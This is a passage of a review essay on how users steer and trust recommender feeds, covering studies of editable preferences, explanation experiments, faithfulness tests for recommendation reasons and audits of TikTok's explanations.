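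One participant pressed a button by mistake and quickly lost trust in the system, because they had no easy way to see that the software had done what the button told it to do. Another participant's trust rose just as quickly after a single notice correctly described what their button press had meant. The researchers conclude that trust depended much more on whether the system visibly acted on people's instructions than on how much it let them say. Both incidents come from individual sessions, but they suggest that an undo button and a plain record of recent actions could prevent a good deal of undeserved distrust.

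To fix problems, five participants edited the stored preferences, four reset them or went back to an earlier state, and three told the language model what it had misunderstood. Three tried to correct the feed by pressing more buttons, the only remedy the basic set offers. Three saw the fault and knew how to fix it but decided not to bother, one because they would not want to make the fix after every press.

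The researchers use "preference debt" to mean the maintenance work that builds up as stored signals and rules stop matching what the user wants. Pressing a button takes a second, but the software may keep the resulting rule indefinitely. For example, the climate reader might give climate a weight of +2 in March, then give politics −3 in May because they are tired of an election. In September, a study of how voters respond to carbon taxes would match both rules, score −1 and rank below ordinary posts of the same age. Each rule was reasonable when the reader made it, and neither looks wrong in the list.

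One participant expected to mess up their feed with quick reactions and to visit the preferences every couple of days to repair it. Another began a round by cleaning up the existing preferences, because adding new ones on top of bad ones would only confuse the system. Seven said they would press the buttons constantly but open the list of preferences only every week or two. These are predictions from people who had used the tool for about an hour, so nobody yet knows how fast bad preferences build up or how many users would clean them up.

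The researchers suggest that software could flag contradictions, merge repeated signals and let temporary preferences expire. Expiry would have let the carbon tax study reach the reader, whose irritation with politics ended with the election. But it would also confuse anyone who checks their instructions by reading the feed, because politics would return without any action on their part, so the software would have to tell them that a rule had lapsed.

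### Knowing how a feed works and feeling able to steer it

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people about the recommenders they already used. Fourteen recognised that likes, blocks or searches could affect their recommendations, but twelve felt they had little control. One said that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control". Posts they had dismissed kept coming back, and the settings were hard to find or too basic. People felt more powerful when they could see the effect of an action at once.

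The researchers then showed them a "provotype", a provocative prototype meant to start a discussion. It looked like TikTok and had sliders for how much each kind of personal data should count, a coloured icon on each post showing which kind of data was behind it, and a slider for mixing in random content. The icons linked the settings to the feed, so a user who raised the slider for likes and clicks should have seen more green icons, the colour for that kind of data.

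On a five-point scale, participants gave the prototype an average of 4.63 for transparency and 4.51 for control, compared with 2.95 and 2.77 for existing systems. These ratings show that people liked the design, but they are little evidence of whether it would give them control. The prototype was a mock-up with no recommender behind it, so participants had to imagine what the sliders would do. They were also comparing it with all the real systems they used, whose faults they had had years to discover. Several said that their trust would depend on how well it worked in practice.

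One feature, the "Data Diary", was a log that linked a user's actions to changes in their recommendations, but users couldn't edit it. Five participants criticised it for leaving them passive. One said that information without any means to act on it gave an "illusion of control" and was still frustrating. Even so, participants preferred the diary to being told nothing. Like Pilot's users, some wanted weekly or monthly summaries rather than a complete record.

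Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam (2025), in *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm*, tested the same link between understanding and control with a working system. Their chatbot, TKGPT, turns typed requests into keywords and uses them to choose the next TikTok videos. Fourteen students tried the first version. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average rating was 0.79 for better understanding how recommendations are made, but 0 for feeling in control.

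The first version could only reorder a fixed collection of about 8,400 videos. One student asked for clips of the video game Valorant and got only one, which didn't interest them. The chatbot told students which keywords it was promoting, but it often had few matching videos to promote. For the second version, the researchers let the chatbot search TikTok for new videos and gave the highest-priority request half of the next 32. Fifty adults recruited online rated this version 1.42 for control and 1.24 for both understanding and relevance. A request that fills half the feed is easier to notice, but the two groups were different people, so the improvement can't be attributed to the redesign alone.

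Niu and colleagues based their questions on five folk theories from earlier research. Four are complaints that algorithms narrow people's horizons, reduce people to a crude portrait, hide how they work and exploit their users. The fifth, a favourable one, is that algorithms put the most relevant content first. Participants rated how much the chatbot had eased each complaint and made the videos more relevant. The average rating was highest for the crude portrait, at 1.3, and lowest for narrow horizons, at 0.36. Few participants had tried to use the chatbot to find unfamiliar kinds of video.

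Of the five ratings, only understanding was significantly associated with a sense of control. Among people who answered the other four questions similarly, those who scored one standard deviation higher on understanding tended to score about 0.6 standard deviations higher on control (coefficient 0.615). The coefficient for relevance was 0.047, too small to distinguish from zero.

This seems to clash with what Wu and colleagues heard, but the two findings can fit together. People may feel helpless if they understand a system that doesn't respond to them, but when it does respond, understanding it tells them what to try next. Control may also have come first, since someone who asks for country music and gets it may well conclude that they understand the system. All the ratings came from one questionnaire at the end of the session. With only 50 people, the weak result for relevance doesn't show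 that relevance is unimportant.

The researchers did not test whether participants' understanding was correct, or compare their folk theories before and after. They describe the keyword explanation as highly simplified compared with TikTok's own algorithm, so a participant could have understood TKGPT well but formed a new, mistaken theory that TikTok itself works by keywords.

### Does seeing an effect make the effort worthwhile?

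Perceived efficacy is a user's belief that giving the system input will change what it shows. A theory of motivation that Victor Vroom proposed in 1964 to explain behaviour at work helps to show why this belief matters. Expectancy theory treats the motivation to make an effort as a product of three factors:

motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Expectancy is how likely people think their effort is to lead to a good performance. Instrumentality is how likely they think a good performance is to bring the result, and valence is how much they value that result. For a feed, performance means writing an instruction that expresses what the user wants, and the result is a feed that follows it. Perceived efficacy covers both expectancy and instrumentality.

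Suppose the climate reader is 80% sure they can word a rule well, thinks the software has a 25% chance of acting on a well-worded rule, and values a better feed at 10 points. Their motivation is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2. Then they see that "no party politics" has removed 900 posts, and become 90% sure that the software acts on its rules. Their motivation rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. If rewriting a rule feels like 4 points of trouble, they will do it now but wouldn't have before. The figures are invented, and few people consciously do such sums.

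Seeing the counts can also lower motivation. A user who sees a zero beside every rule may give up, which is the right decision if the software really is ignoring the rules. A zero beside only one rule is more useful because it suggests that the rule is badly worded. The Pilot user who saw a single zero stopped adding filters that would have done nothing.

Because the factors multiply, showing people the effects of their input will do little for those who don't care much about the feed. One Pilot participant would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food. Five said curating a feed was incompatible with their reasons for opening one. One of them said that if social media began to feel like work, they would "just close my tab and open Reddit".

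El Malki and colleagues use Vroom's theory to interpret the difference between Bonsai users who worked hard on their feeds and those who soon stopped. They suggest that showing users more clearly how the system turns input into output would strengthen their belief in it and make the effort feel more worthwhile. They didn't measure any of the theory's three factors, so this is a hypothesis.

### What Compass adds

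*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, that lets users write preferences such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". While they watch, the extension sometimes asks whether a video fits one of their preferences and uses the answers to refine that preference. It also summarizes each preference's effects for them, such as how many matching videos it has brought up in the past 48 hours.

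Compass also changes the feed. When fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "see more" preference, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend similar ones. If that has little effect, it inserts matching videos into the feed directly. It hides videos that match an "avoid" preference, and it shows the user a brief notice when it intervenes.

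Eight people used Compass and seven used a stripped-down version, in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Both versions let users write preferences. The stripped-down version adjusted the feed once for each new "see more" preference and filtered out unwanted videos. To have the feed adjusted again, users had to open a separate page and press a button.

| | Compass (8 people) | Stripped-down version (7 people) |
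|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that matched "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Background adjustments, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Average rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but the researchers rightly call the results suggestive because the groups were small and came from a university population. The two groups created similar numbers of preferences, but the seven people with the stripped-down version together made only one refinement in ten days.

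This seems to be what expectancy theory predicts. People who saw their preferences having an effect kept working on them. By contrast, one person with the stripped-down version said, "I sometimes didn't know if I was being too vague in my preferences." In Vroom's terms, this person doubted their own performance and couldn't settle the doubt without feedback.

People with Compass also used YouTube's own like and dislike buttons significantly more. With Compass installed, pressing a button could immediately lead to a new preference, whereas YouTube responds after a delay and without any visible sign. Barua and colleagues conclude that people seem to need to see the effects of such controls before they feel worth using.

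The comparison can't show this, however, because the two versions differed in too many ways. Compass prompted people during viewing, displayed summaries and notices, steered YouTube's algorithm automatically and inserted videos. Only the summaries and notices served mainly to make effects visible, and any of the other features could have produced the results.

The prompts alone could account for most of the refinements. Of the 92 that people made with Compass, 73 happened inside the feed, often when people answered Compass's questions. The other 19 were made on a separate page, as they would have been in the stripped-down version. That is still about 2.4 per person, against 0.14 with the stripped-down version, so convenience may not fully explain the difference. But the prompts also reminded people that Compass existed. One person with the stripped-down version called it "out of sight, out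 of mind" and forgot about it.

The share of wanted videos is even weaker evidence about visibility. Compass adjusted the feed more than three times as often as the other version and inserted 107 videos, so its users would probably have seen more of what they wanted even if it had told them nothing. The better feed could also explain why they felt more in control. For "avoid" preferences, where both versions hid matching videos automatically, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

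The inserted videos also make it harder for users to judge from the feed whether their instructions were carried out. Barua and colleagues say the videos' main value is to give users an immediate sense that the feed is responding while the slower steering takes effect. A user who asks for science facts and sees one on the next swipe might reasonably think that YouTube has learned this preference, when the extension inserted the video. If the user then uninstalled Compass, the feed could drift back towards its earlier recommendations.

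One Compass user noticed a shortfall, which none of the six Pilot users had. This person had expected to see all their preferences about equally often and felt that they didn't. Users had never been promised equal shares, so this person was judging the feed by their own rule. A summary can help here only if it also states the software's target, such as the 6% threshold.

To isolate the effect of visibility, researchers would have to give two groups the same prompts, steering and inserted videos, but show the summaries and notices to only one. If seeing an effect makes the effort feel worthwhile, the group that sees them should refine its preferences more often from the start, while the two feeds are still equally good. The researchers would also need to ask people beforehand how much they care about their feeds, because a summary of what a preference has done is unlikely to motivate someone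 who opened YouTube to unwind.

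## Does showing more of the process raise trust?

Some experiments isolate the effect of explanations better than the Compass comparison does, because every group uses the same kind of system and only the explanation changes. They suggest that explanations usually help people understand a system but raise trust only under some conditions. Most measured trust by asking people to rate it and recorded little of what they did afterwards.

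In 2002, Sinha and Swearingen studied five music recommenders and found that users liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when the recommendations seemed transparent to them (cited in Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008, *The effects of transparency on trust*). This doesn't show that transparency caused the confidence, because someone who gets a song by a favourite band will like the recommendation and also see at once why it came up.

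### A museum recommender with a "why" link

Cramer and colleagues tested the idea by giving 60 people one of three versions of a system that recommends works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam based on their ratings of other works. Each person had to choose six works for a short presentation about their taste in art. Nineteen of them had a "why?" link under every recommendation, which listed what the work had in common with works they had liked, such as the artist or the theme. Another 19 saw a percentage showing how sure the system was, and 22 saw neither.

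People with the link chose significantly more of the system's recommendations for their final six works than people who saw neither the link nor the percentages (a median of two compared with one). But they did not rate their trust in the system significantly higher (a median of 4.7 compared with 4.2 on a seven-point scale). In a hypothetical scenario, about half of each group chose to let the system pick further works for them (10 of the 19 people with the link and 11 of the 22 with neither). The percentages had no significant effect on either choices or trust.

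People may have learned more from the link about the painting than about the system. Someone who learns that a still life shares a theme with one they liked has a reason to look at it again, whatever they think of the software. Similarly, a label such as "because you follow this glaciologist" may get the climate reader to open a post without convincing them that the feed follows their instructions.

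The experiment was too small to show that the link had no effect on trust. With about 20 people per group and ratings this spread out, researchers would miss a true difference of half a point more often than they would find it. The result for choices may also overstate the link's effect, because Cramer and colleagues left out anyone in that group who never clicked it, and people who click may already be more interested in recommendations.

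The researchers also analysed interviews with 21 participants to see how well they understood the system. Those with the link described how it worked more accurately. But how well people thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they actually did (a correlation of 0.005, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

### When the result is a surprise

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) ran an experiment on an outcome that mattered to people, their essay grades in an online course. Classmates marked the essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and careless markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see only the grade, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or both plus the raw grades from each classmate. Learners answered four questions on the same page, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from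 0 to 6.

Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell who had expected a better result. The table shows average trust scores. A grade counts as disappointing if it was more than two points below the learner's self-assigned grade.

| What learners saw | Disappointing grade | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Also how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
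| Also the raw grades from classmates | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed by it trusted the system much less than the others. The explanation closed this gap, but showing the raw grades reopened it. Across all 103 learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust, so a researcher who ignored learners' expectations would have found no significant effect of transparency. Kizilcec suggests that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

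With the explanation, the average trust score was 0.70 higher among disappointed learners and 0.48 lower among the others. Both differences helped close the gap, though the second may be due to chance. One of the four questions behind the "trust" score asked how well learners understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score just by being informative. All four answers were ratings, and Kizilcec didn't record whether anyone appealed against a grade or left the course.

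Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, directly tested the role of expectations with 227 single people in the United States. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, participants answered questions on a fictitious dating site. They read on the site that it normally found five "Top Picks", then received two, five or ten. They were given a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none, and rated their trust in the site.

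Detailed explanations raised trust when people got either fewer or more matches than the site had led them to expect. When they got the five they expected, a brief explanation worked better. The experiment supports Kizilcec's view that an explanation's effect depends on what people expected, and extends it to better results than people expected, which he had too little data to study.

The two experiments seem to disagree about the effect of more detail, perhaps because they added different kinds. Kizilcec's learners saw the marks their classmates had given them, while the dating site's users read a fuller account of the algorithm. Disappointed people may therefore welcome more explanation of the method but react badly to the raw results behind a decision. This explanation is tentative, because the dating experiment had only about 25 people in each of its nine groups.

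Typed instructions probably make such surprises more common. El Malki and colleagues found that building a feed from a written request raised people's expectations that the posts would faithfully reflect their goals. If the climate reader expects fifty posts and gets five, that is a good time to show what each filter removed. If the feed looks about right, a one-line explanation may be enough.

### Understanding improves more reliably than trust

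*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. Every explanation made people more aware of how the feed worked. The explanations also helped people decide whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw, but were less useful for judging whether its output was correct or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently.

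This is to be expected, because a general explanation can't show whether the filter removed the right posts yesterday. Rader and colleagues asked people for their beliefs and judgments, and people can form a view about bias that is wrong.

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Is explanation the cure?* (2026), compared global, local and joint explanations. A global explanation describes how a recommender works in general, a local one gives the reason for a single item, and a joint one does both. One joint explanation, for a film recommender, described how the system compares films with a person's profile, then said that a particular science-fiction film was a 75% fit.

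People understood the system best with joint explanations, both in their own opinion and when Wang tested them. These explanations also raised trust a little as plain text, but not with illustrations added. Eye-tracking showed that people who looked at explanations for longer understood the system better but did not trust it more.

In a second experiment, with a news recommender, joint explanations again improved understanding. People who knew more about AI, had more skill with it and viewed it more favourably gained the most, and in some cases came to trust the system more. Those with less knowledge and skill generally gained no understanding, and their trust hardly changed. The academics in the Bonsai study were probably the sort of people who benefit most from explanations.

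Wang's results support the pattern in the museum study, where the link improved understanding but had no clear effect on trust. An exploratory analysis also suggests how understanding and trust might be connected. Explanations improved people's actual understanding, which made them feel that they understood, and this feeling went with higher trust. Cramer and colleagues had found no relationship between actual and perceived understanding, but in only 21 people. The order of steps in Wang's analysis still needs to be tested, because people who already trust a system may also say they understand it.

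In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI systems and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This fits the encouraging result from the music recommenders and makes it hard to argue that explanations generally reduce trust. The finding is much less useful as a guide to a particular feed, because an average across studies can hide groups that respond in opposite ways, as Kizilcec's learners did. The correlation also can't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

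The content of an explanation may also affect which kind of trust it raises. Cramer and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Wang and Benbasat with software that recommended digital cameras. Explaining how the software reached its advice made people more likely to think it both competent and well-meaning. Explaining why it asked its questions and why its advice suited the user affected only whether people thought it well-meaning. The climate reader who doubts both the software's ability and the company's motives may therefore need to see how the rules worked and also be told that the feed exists to serve its readers.

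### How disclosure can lower trust

Kizilcec offers two possible reasons why the raw grades lowered trust. They may have confused people, since learners who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who saw only the explanation. Or they may have drawn attention away from a fair method and back to a result that felt unfair. For example, a learner who sees that three classmates gave the essay 9, 8 and 3 may focus on the 3 and find the explanation about adjusting for harsh markers less convincing.

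The second reason applies to any process that people dislike once they see it. Bonsai prompted its model to keep neutral posts "liberally", and a reader who had asked only for climate research might well object if they found out. The Facebook user who discovered in 2013 that a filter had been hiding a friend's posts felt lied to. A company could avoid such reactions by saying less, but then users wouldn't learn of practices they have good reason to complain about.

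People don't always mind learning that a system is trying to influence them. *Being transparent about personalization* (2026) examined prompts, some of them personalised, that encouraged people to choose healthier food online. Telling people about the prompts did not change how acceptable they found them or how free they felt to choose, and there was no sign that it made the prompts less effective at encouraging healthier choices. A prompt to eat better is easier to accept than a feed designed to hold attention, so the result may not carry over to social media.

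Too much information can also confuse and tire users. In a 2000 experiment by Herlocker and colleagues, people rated how likely they were to see a recommended film after reading one of 21 explanations. A chart of other users' ratings was the most convincing, while some hard-to-understand explanations, such as correlations between items, made people less willing to see the film. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants in a game-like experiment valued detailed explanations, but too much text or too many numbers left them tired and confused. Similarly, Pilot's users welcomed totals but rejected figures beside single posts.

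An explanation can fail even when it is a product's main feature. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) evaluated a conversational adviser for choosing a laptop and found that its central transparency feature caused the most severe usability problem. The sample was small and entirely British, and the researchers did not test a version without the feature. They also relied on observation and self-reports. The study can therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often.

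If readers trust the feed less because they misunderstood a table of removals, a simpler table should help. If they understood the table and object to what the feed removed, the designers need to change the filter or let readers change it.

### Trust that follows quality

Most of these experiments count higher trust as a success, but a user who trusts a broken recommender is worse off than one who doubts it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's quality.

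Suppose one version of the climate reader's feed removes 90% of party-political posts and another removes 40%. Researchers show each version to a different group, ask what percentage of those posts they think it removes, and treat the answer as a measure of trust in the filter. The "average error" is the gap between each group's answer and the true percentage, averaged over the two versions. All the figures are invented.

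| What users see | Answer for the 90% filter | Answer for the 40% filter | Average answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts only | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| A note: "We respect your choices" | 80 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| Counts and a sample of what the filter caught and missed | 85 | 35 | 60 | 5 |

The note raises trust by 20 points but doesn't help users tell the good filter from the bad one. The counts and sample make people's answers much more accurate without changing average trust, so an experiment that measured only the average would miss their benefit. They give users with the bad filter a reason to rewrite their rule, while users who saw the note would probably leave theirs unchanged.

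The museum recommender provides some evidence of calibration. A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), compared how competent people thought the system was with how well it had performed for them. On one measure of performance, the two were related among people who could see why the system had recommended a work, but not among those who couldn't. The "why?" link may therefore have helped people notice when their recommendations were poor, a benefit that the average trust rating did not capture.

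Other experiments either don't show whether people's trust was well calibrated or suggest that it wasn't. Kizilcec did not check whether disappointed learners' grades were accurate, so the explanation may have reassured some people whose essays deserved higher grades. On the invented dating site, the number of matches depended on people's experimental group, not their answers, but a detailed, false explanation of a matching algorithm still raised their trust.

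*Trust Me on This* (2026) tested judgment more directly, using AI systems that look up documents before they answer a question. Participants compared two answers, one objectively better, and the researchers measured how explanations changed which one they trusted. They did not always trust the better one. Naming the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and participants largely ignored sources on matters of opinion. By contrast, a source label on a feed shows how a post got there, not whether its claims are correct. Readers could easily take "From your search for 'glaciers'" as a sign that a post about glaciers is reliable.

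Each participant in that study judged answers both with and without explanations. *From latent factors to language* (2025) gives a reason to be careful with such designs: asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others, which can influence their ratings. In its experiment with film recommendations, each of four groups therefore received a different explanation, or none. The same caution applies to Pilot, where all ten people tried three sets of controls in one session.

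Learning whether a system was right may do more for trust than learning how it works. Knowledge at Wharton reports two web experiments in which 800 and 711 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. Feedback on whether the AI had been right affected trust more than making the AI easier to interpret. Both had at most a modest effect on how well people predicted.

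For the climate reader, the closest thing to this feedback is a sample of the posts the filter removed and the political posts it missed. We can't tell from a speed-dating task whether such a sample would calibrate trust in a feed. To find out, researchers could give half the participants a working filter and half a faulty one, show the sample to half of each group, and count how many people correct the faulty filter and how many needlessly change the working one.

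### Seeing a system and being able to change it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford object to an assumption behind much of this work. They argue that people who call for transparency often assume that seeing inside a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to holding someone to account, when either step can fail.

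Users can read a recommender system's code and still not understand the system, which also includes its data, the people who maintain it and the company's aims. The system also keeps changing, so what a user sees today may be out of date tomorrow. Even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular result. A company can also hide important information by releasing so much else that nobody finds it.

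Accountability can fail even when people fully understand a system. If a company has no reason to respond, users who learn about a harmful practice can't stop it and may become cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. They want people to examine who has power over whom across the whole system, as well as what happens inside the algorithm.

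A reader of Bonsai's code would have the second problem. They could find and understand the instruction to keep neutral posts, but they couldn't turn it off in the settings.

One response is to reveal detail in steps and connect each step to something the user can change. El Malki and colleagues draw on earlier work that recommends this gradual disclosure and warns that information people can't act on may give them a false sense of agency. Wu and colleagues' participants had made the same complaint about an activity diary they could read but not edit. The laptop study also ends by recommending filters, sliders and sorting that users control.

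The climate reader's feed might begin with the line "900 political posts removed." Tapping it could open 20 of those posts, each with a button to keep similar ones. Another tap could show the rule and the model's full instructions, with an option to edit them. *Behind the Feed* (2026) provides terms for comparing such designs. It classifies the notes and panels on social media by where they appear, how much effort they take to open, how specific they are and what they let the user do. Whether the explanations are true is outside its scope.

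The evidence for disclosing information in steps is more limited than its popularity suggests. Wang recommends layers with optional detail, particularly when users differ in knowledge, but the experiments compared the content and format of explanations rather than layers. *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) makes a similar recommendation for automated investment advice, but presents its claims as propositions for later studies to test. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* found promise in interactive explanations that show how a different input would have changed the result, though it measured trust only through ratings.

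The reply also addresses only part of the objection. A button that keeps more climate papers gives the reader control over one feed, but the company still decides what the buttons can do and what the feed is for. Splitting the detail into steps reduces the reader's work but doesn't eliminate it.

The steps also help only if people open them. Cramer and colleagues had to allow for participants who never clicked "why?", and half of Pilot's users said they would open an explanation only if something looked wrong. Nothing looks wrong when a paper is wrongly removed, so the first line has to give the reader a reason to check. "900 political posts removed" might not be enough, but adding "including 180 that mention climate research" probably would be.

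## Can explanations and controls win trust without being true?

A line such as "900 political posts removed, including 180 that mention climate research" helps the climate reader only if the software counted the posts, but the line would look the same if the company made the numbers up. Researchers have given people empty explanations and fake controls to see whether they trust them anyway. Empty explanations worked surprisingly well in one small experiment. Research in 2018 suggested that fake controls had a strong effect, but a later study of 762 people found only a slight one.

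### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced a recommendation, while a plausible one only has to sound right to the reader. *FIRE* (2025), a paper on explaining recommendations, lists faithfulness first among its principles for a good explanation and defines it as being "grounded in the model's actual decision logic".

Suppose the climate reader sees a post labelled "Because you follow this glaciologist". The label is plausible because the reader does follow the glaciologist. But if the post is a very popular video that the software would have shown anyway, the label is not faithful. A faithful label can also be implausible. A post might rank high because the reader once watched a football clip to the end late at night, but few people would believe a label that gave this reason.

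Users can judge plausibility for themselves because they know their own tastes and habits. To judge faithfulness, someone has to experiment on the recommender.

### Taking the named reason away

The most direct way to test whether an explanation is true is counterfactual. The tester removes the factor it names, reruns the recommender and checks whether the post ranks lower.

1. Save everything the recommender used, including the available posts, the user's data, the software version and the time. Note the post's position.
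2. Remove only the named factor. For the glaciologist, this means deleting the follow but keeping the reader's likes, searches and other follows.
3. Run every stage again, from gathering posts to ranking them. Ranking the old pool again is not enough, because the follow may have brought the post into the pool.
4. Compare the two positions. If the post falls out of the feed or a long way down, the factor mattered. If the post barely moves, the explanation fails.
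5. If the recommender has a random element, repeat both runs many times and compare the averages.

In the invented example below, the feed shows 50 posts. Two posts by the glaciologist carry the label "Because you follow this glaciologist".

| | Field notes from an Alpine glacier | Video of a collapsing iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the real feed | 12 | 3 |
| Position without the follow | 188 | 4 |
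| Position if the post's popularity didn't count | 14 | 210 |
| Does the label pass? | Yes | No |

Without the follow, the reader would never have seen the field notes, so their label passes. The video would have dropped only one place. It reached the feed because millions of people had watched it, so a faithful label would read "Popular on this platform". A reader who unfollowed the glaciologist to get rid of such videos would lose the field notes instead.

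A label that is partly right can also fail the test. Suppose a third post reaches the pool through both the follow and the reader's saved search for "glaciers". If the tester removes only one, the other still brings the post in, so neither seems to matter until the tester removes both. The faithful label here is "You follow this glaciologist and search for glaciers", ideally with a note that either would have been enough.

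An explanation can pass the test without being useful. "Because you have an account" would pass for every post, since there would be no feed without an account.

Readers can try a rough version of this test by unfollowing the glaciologist and refreshing the feed, much as some of Pilot's users reversed a preference to see what changed. A proper test on an ordinary feed needs access to the recommender and its data, so usually only the company can run it.

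### Reasons from the ranking and reasons written afterwards

Some explanations come from the calculation that ranked the post. If MySky's panel shows the same numbers that the ranking uses, its explanations are necessarily faithful to the ranking, but they may still leave out a lot. "Predicted engagement: +3.1" can be accurate without showing why the model predicted that the reader would engage.

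The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how older methods fill in templates or extract logical rules from the recommender, while language models can write explanations directly. Even a template such as "Because you follow ___" is faithful only if the software fills the gap with something that affected the ranking.

The usual risk with a language model is that it writes the reason after another system has made the choice. If the model receives only the reader's follows and the iceberg video, it has no information about the video's popularity score. It may well write "Because you follow this glaciologist and care about melting ice", which is fluent, personal and wrong in the same way as the label in the table. *From latent factors to language* notes that most methods based on language models likewise explain a recommender whose workings are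 hidden. The paper tries a safer arrangement, in which the recommender is interpretable and the language model puts its workings into words.

Training can make a language model's explanations more plausible. According to the survey, some researchers train models on explanations that people have annotated, or reward them for explanations that fit users' preferences. Unless the reward also depends on whether the explanation matches how the system ranked the items, the model learns to write explanations that people like.

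*FIRE* objects to using customer reviews as a standard for explanations. A review records why somebody enjoyed a film, whereas an explanation should identify what led the system to recommend it. The paper quotes outputs from earlier systems, including "this is a great movie" and a remark about not being a fan of Mel Gibson. Common metrics reward similarity to a reference text, so a sentence can score highly even if it has nothing to do with the recommendation.

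These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. They also come from models that are weak by 2026 standards. A stronger model would write a more convincing sentence, but not a more faithful one unless the model also had access to the ranking.

When the language model is itself the recommender, the system can show the reasoning the model wrote before choosing. The survey counts this as an improvement in explainability. The counterfactual test applies here too. If the reasoning cites the reader's interest in glaciers, the tester can delete that interest and see whether the choice changes.

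Measuring whether people like an explanation is much easier than testing it in this way, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compares how people and language models rate explanations of film recommendations. It cites earlier evidence that explanations can persuade people to accept a recommendation without being factual, so it includes conditions in which the model writing the explanation could not use truthful information about the user's preferences or the recommender's method. It also measures whether participants intended to follow the recommendation.

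The language models that rated the explanations were given three films from a person's history, the recommended film, and the explanation, but nothing about how the recommender had chosen the film. With only that information, a human or machine rater can judge whether an explanation fits the person's taste, but not whether it is faithful to how the film was chosen. A high score from such a rater is therefore evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

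### TikTok's reasons for accounts that never commented

When TikTok introduced its "why this video" explanations, it said they would "help people understand why a particular video has been recommended to them". The Pixel Envy blog post *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, which quotes the announcement, welcomed the tool but found its explanations limited in language and scope.

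Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked whether TikTok's explanations for its recommendations were accurate. They used sockpuppets, which are accounts run by software, so they had a full record of what each account had done. They compared the explanations with this record and with information about the videos.

TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, even though that account had never commented on anything. The researchers also found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such a reason may be true, but users learn little from it about why they in particular are seeing the video.

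The method catches only the most obvious errors. If an account had commented on one cooking video and then received the "commented" label under fifty others, the label would match the record even if comments played no part in the ranking. So the share of unfaithful explanations could be higher than the share that contradicted the record. The mismatch alone doesn't show its cause. TikTok may have used "commented" loosely for any kind of engagement, or it may have attached reasons without checking them against the account's history.

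Most people would not notice if the explanation "You commented on similar videos" were false. Someone who comments every day would believe it, and someone who rarely comments might assume they had forgotten.

The audit describes TikTok as it was in or before 2024, and the company may have changed its explanations since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The 34% figure shows that a major platform has given users false reasons on a large scale, but it should not be read as an estimate of how often TikTok does so at the end of 2026.

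### Explanations with nothing in them

False explanations can win trust partly because people respond to the form of a reason as well as its content. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all.

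Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea on a recommender. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" ones, which are phrased like reasons but have no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie needs and nutritional values, and also saw the app's level of certainty. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with three statements and how many chose the salad.

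| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm provides truthful information" | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

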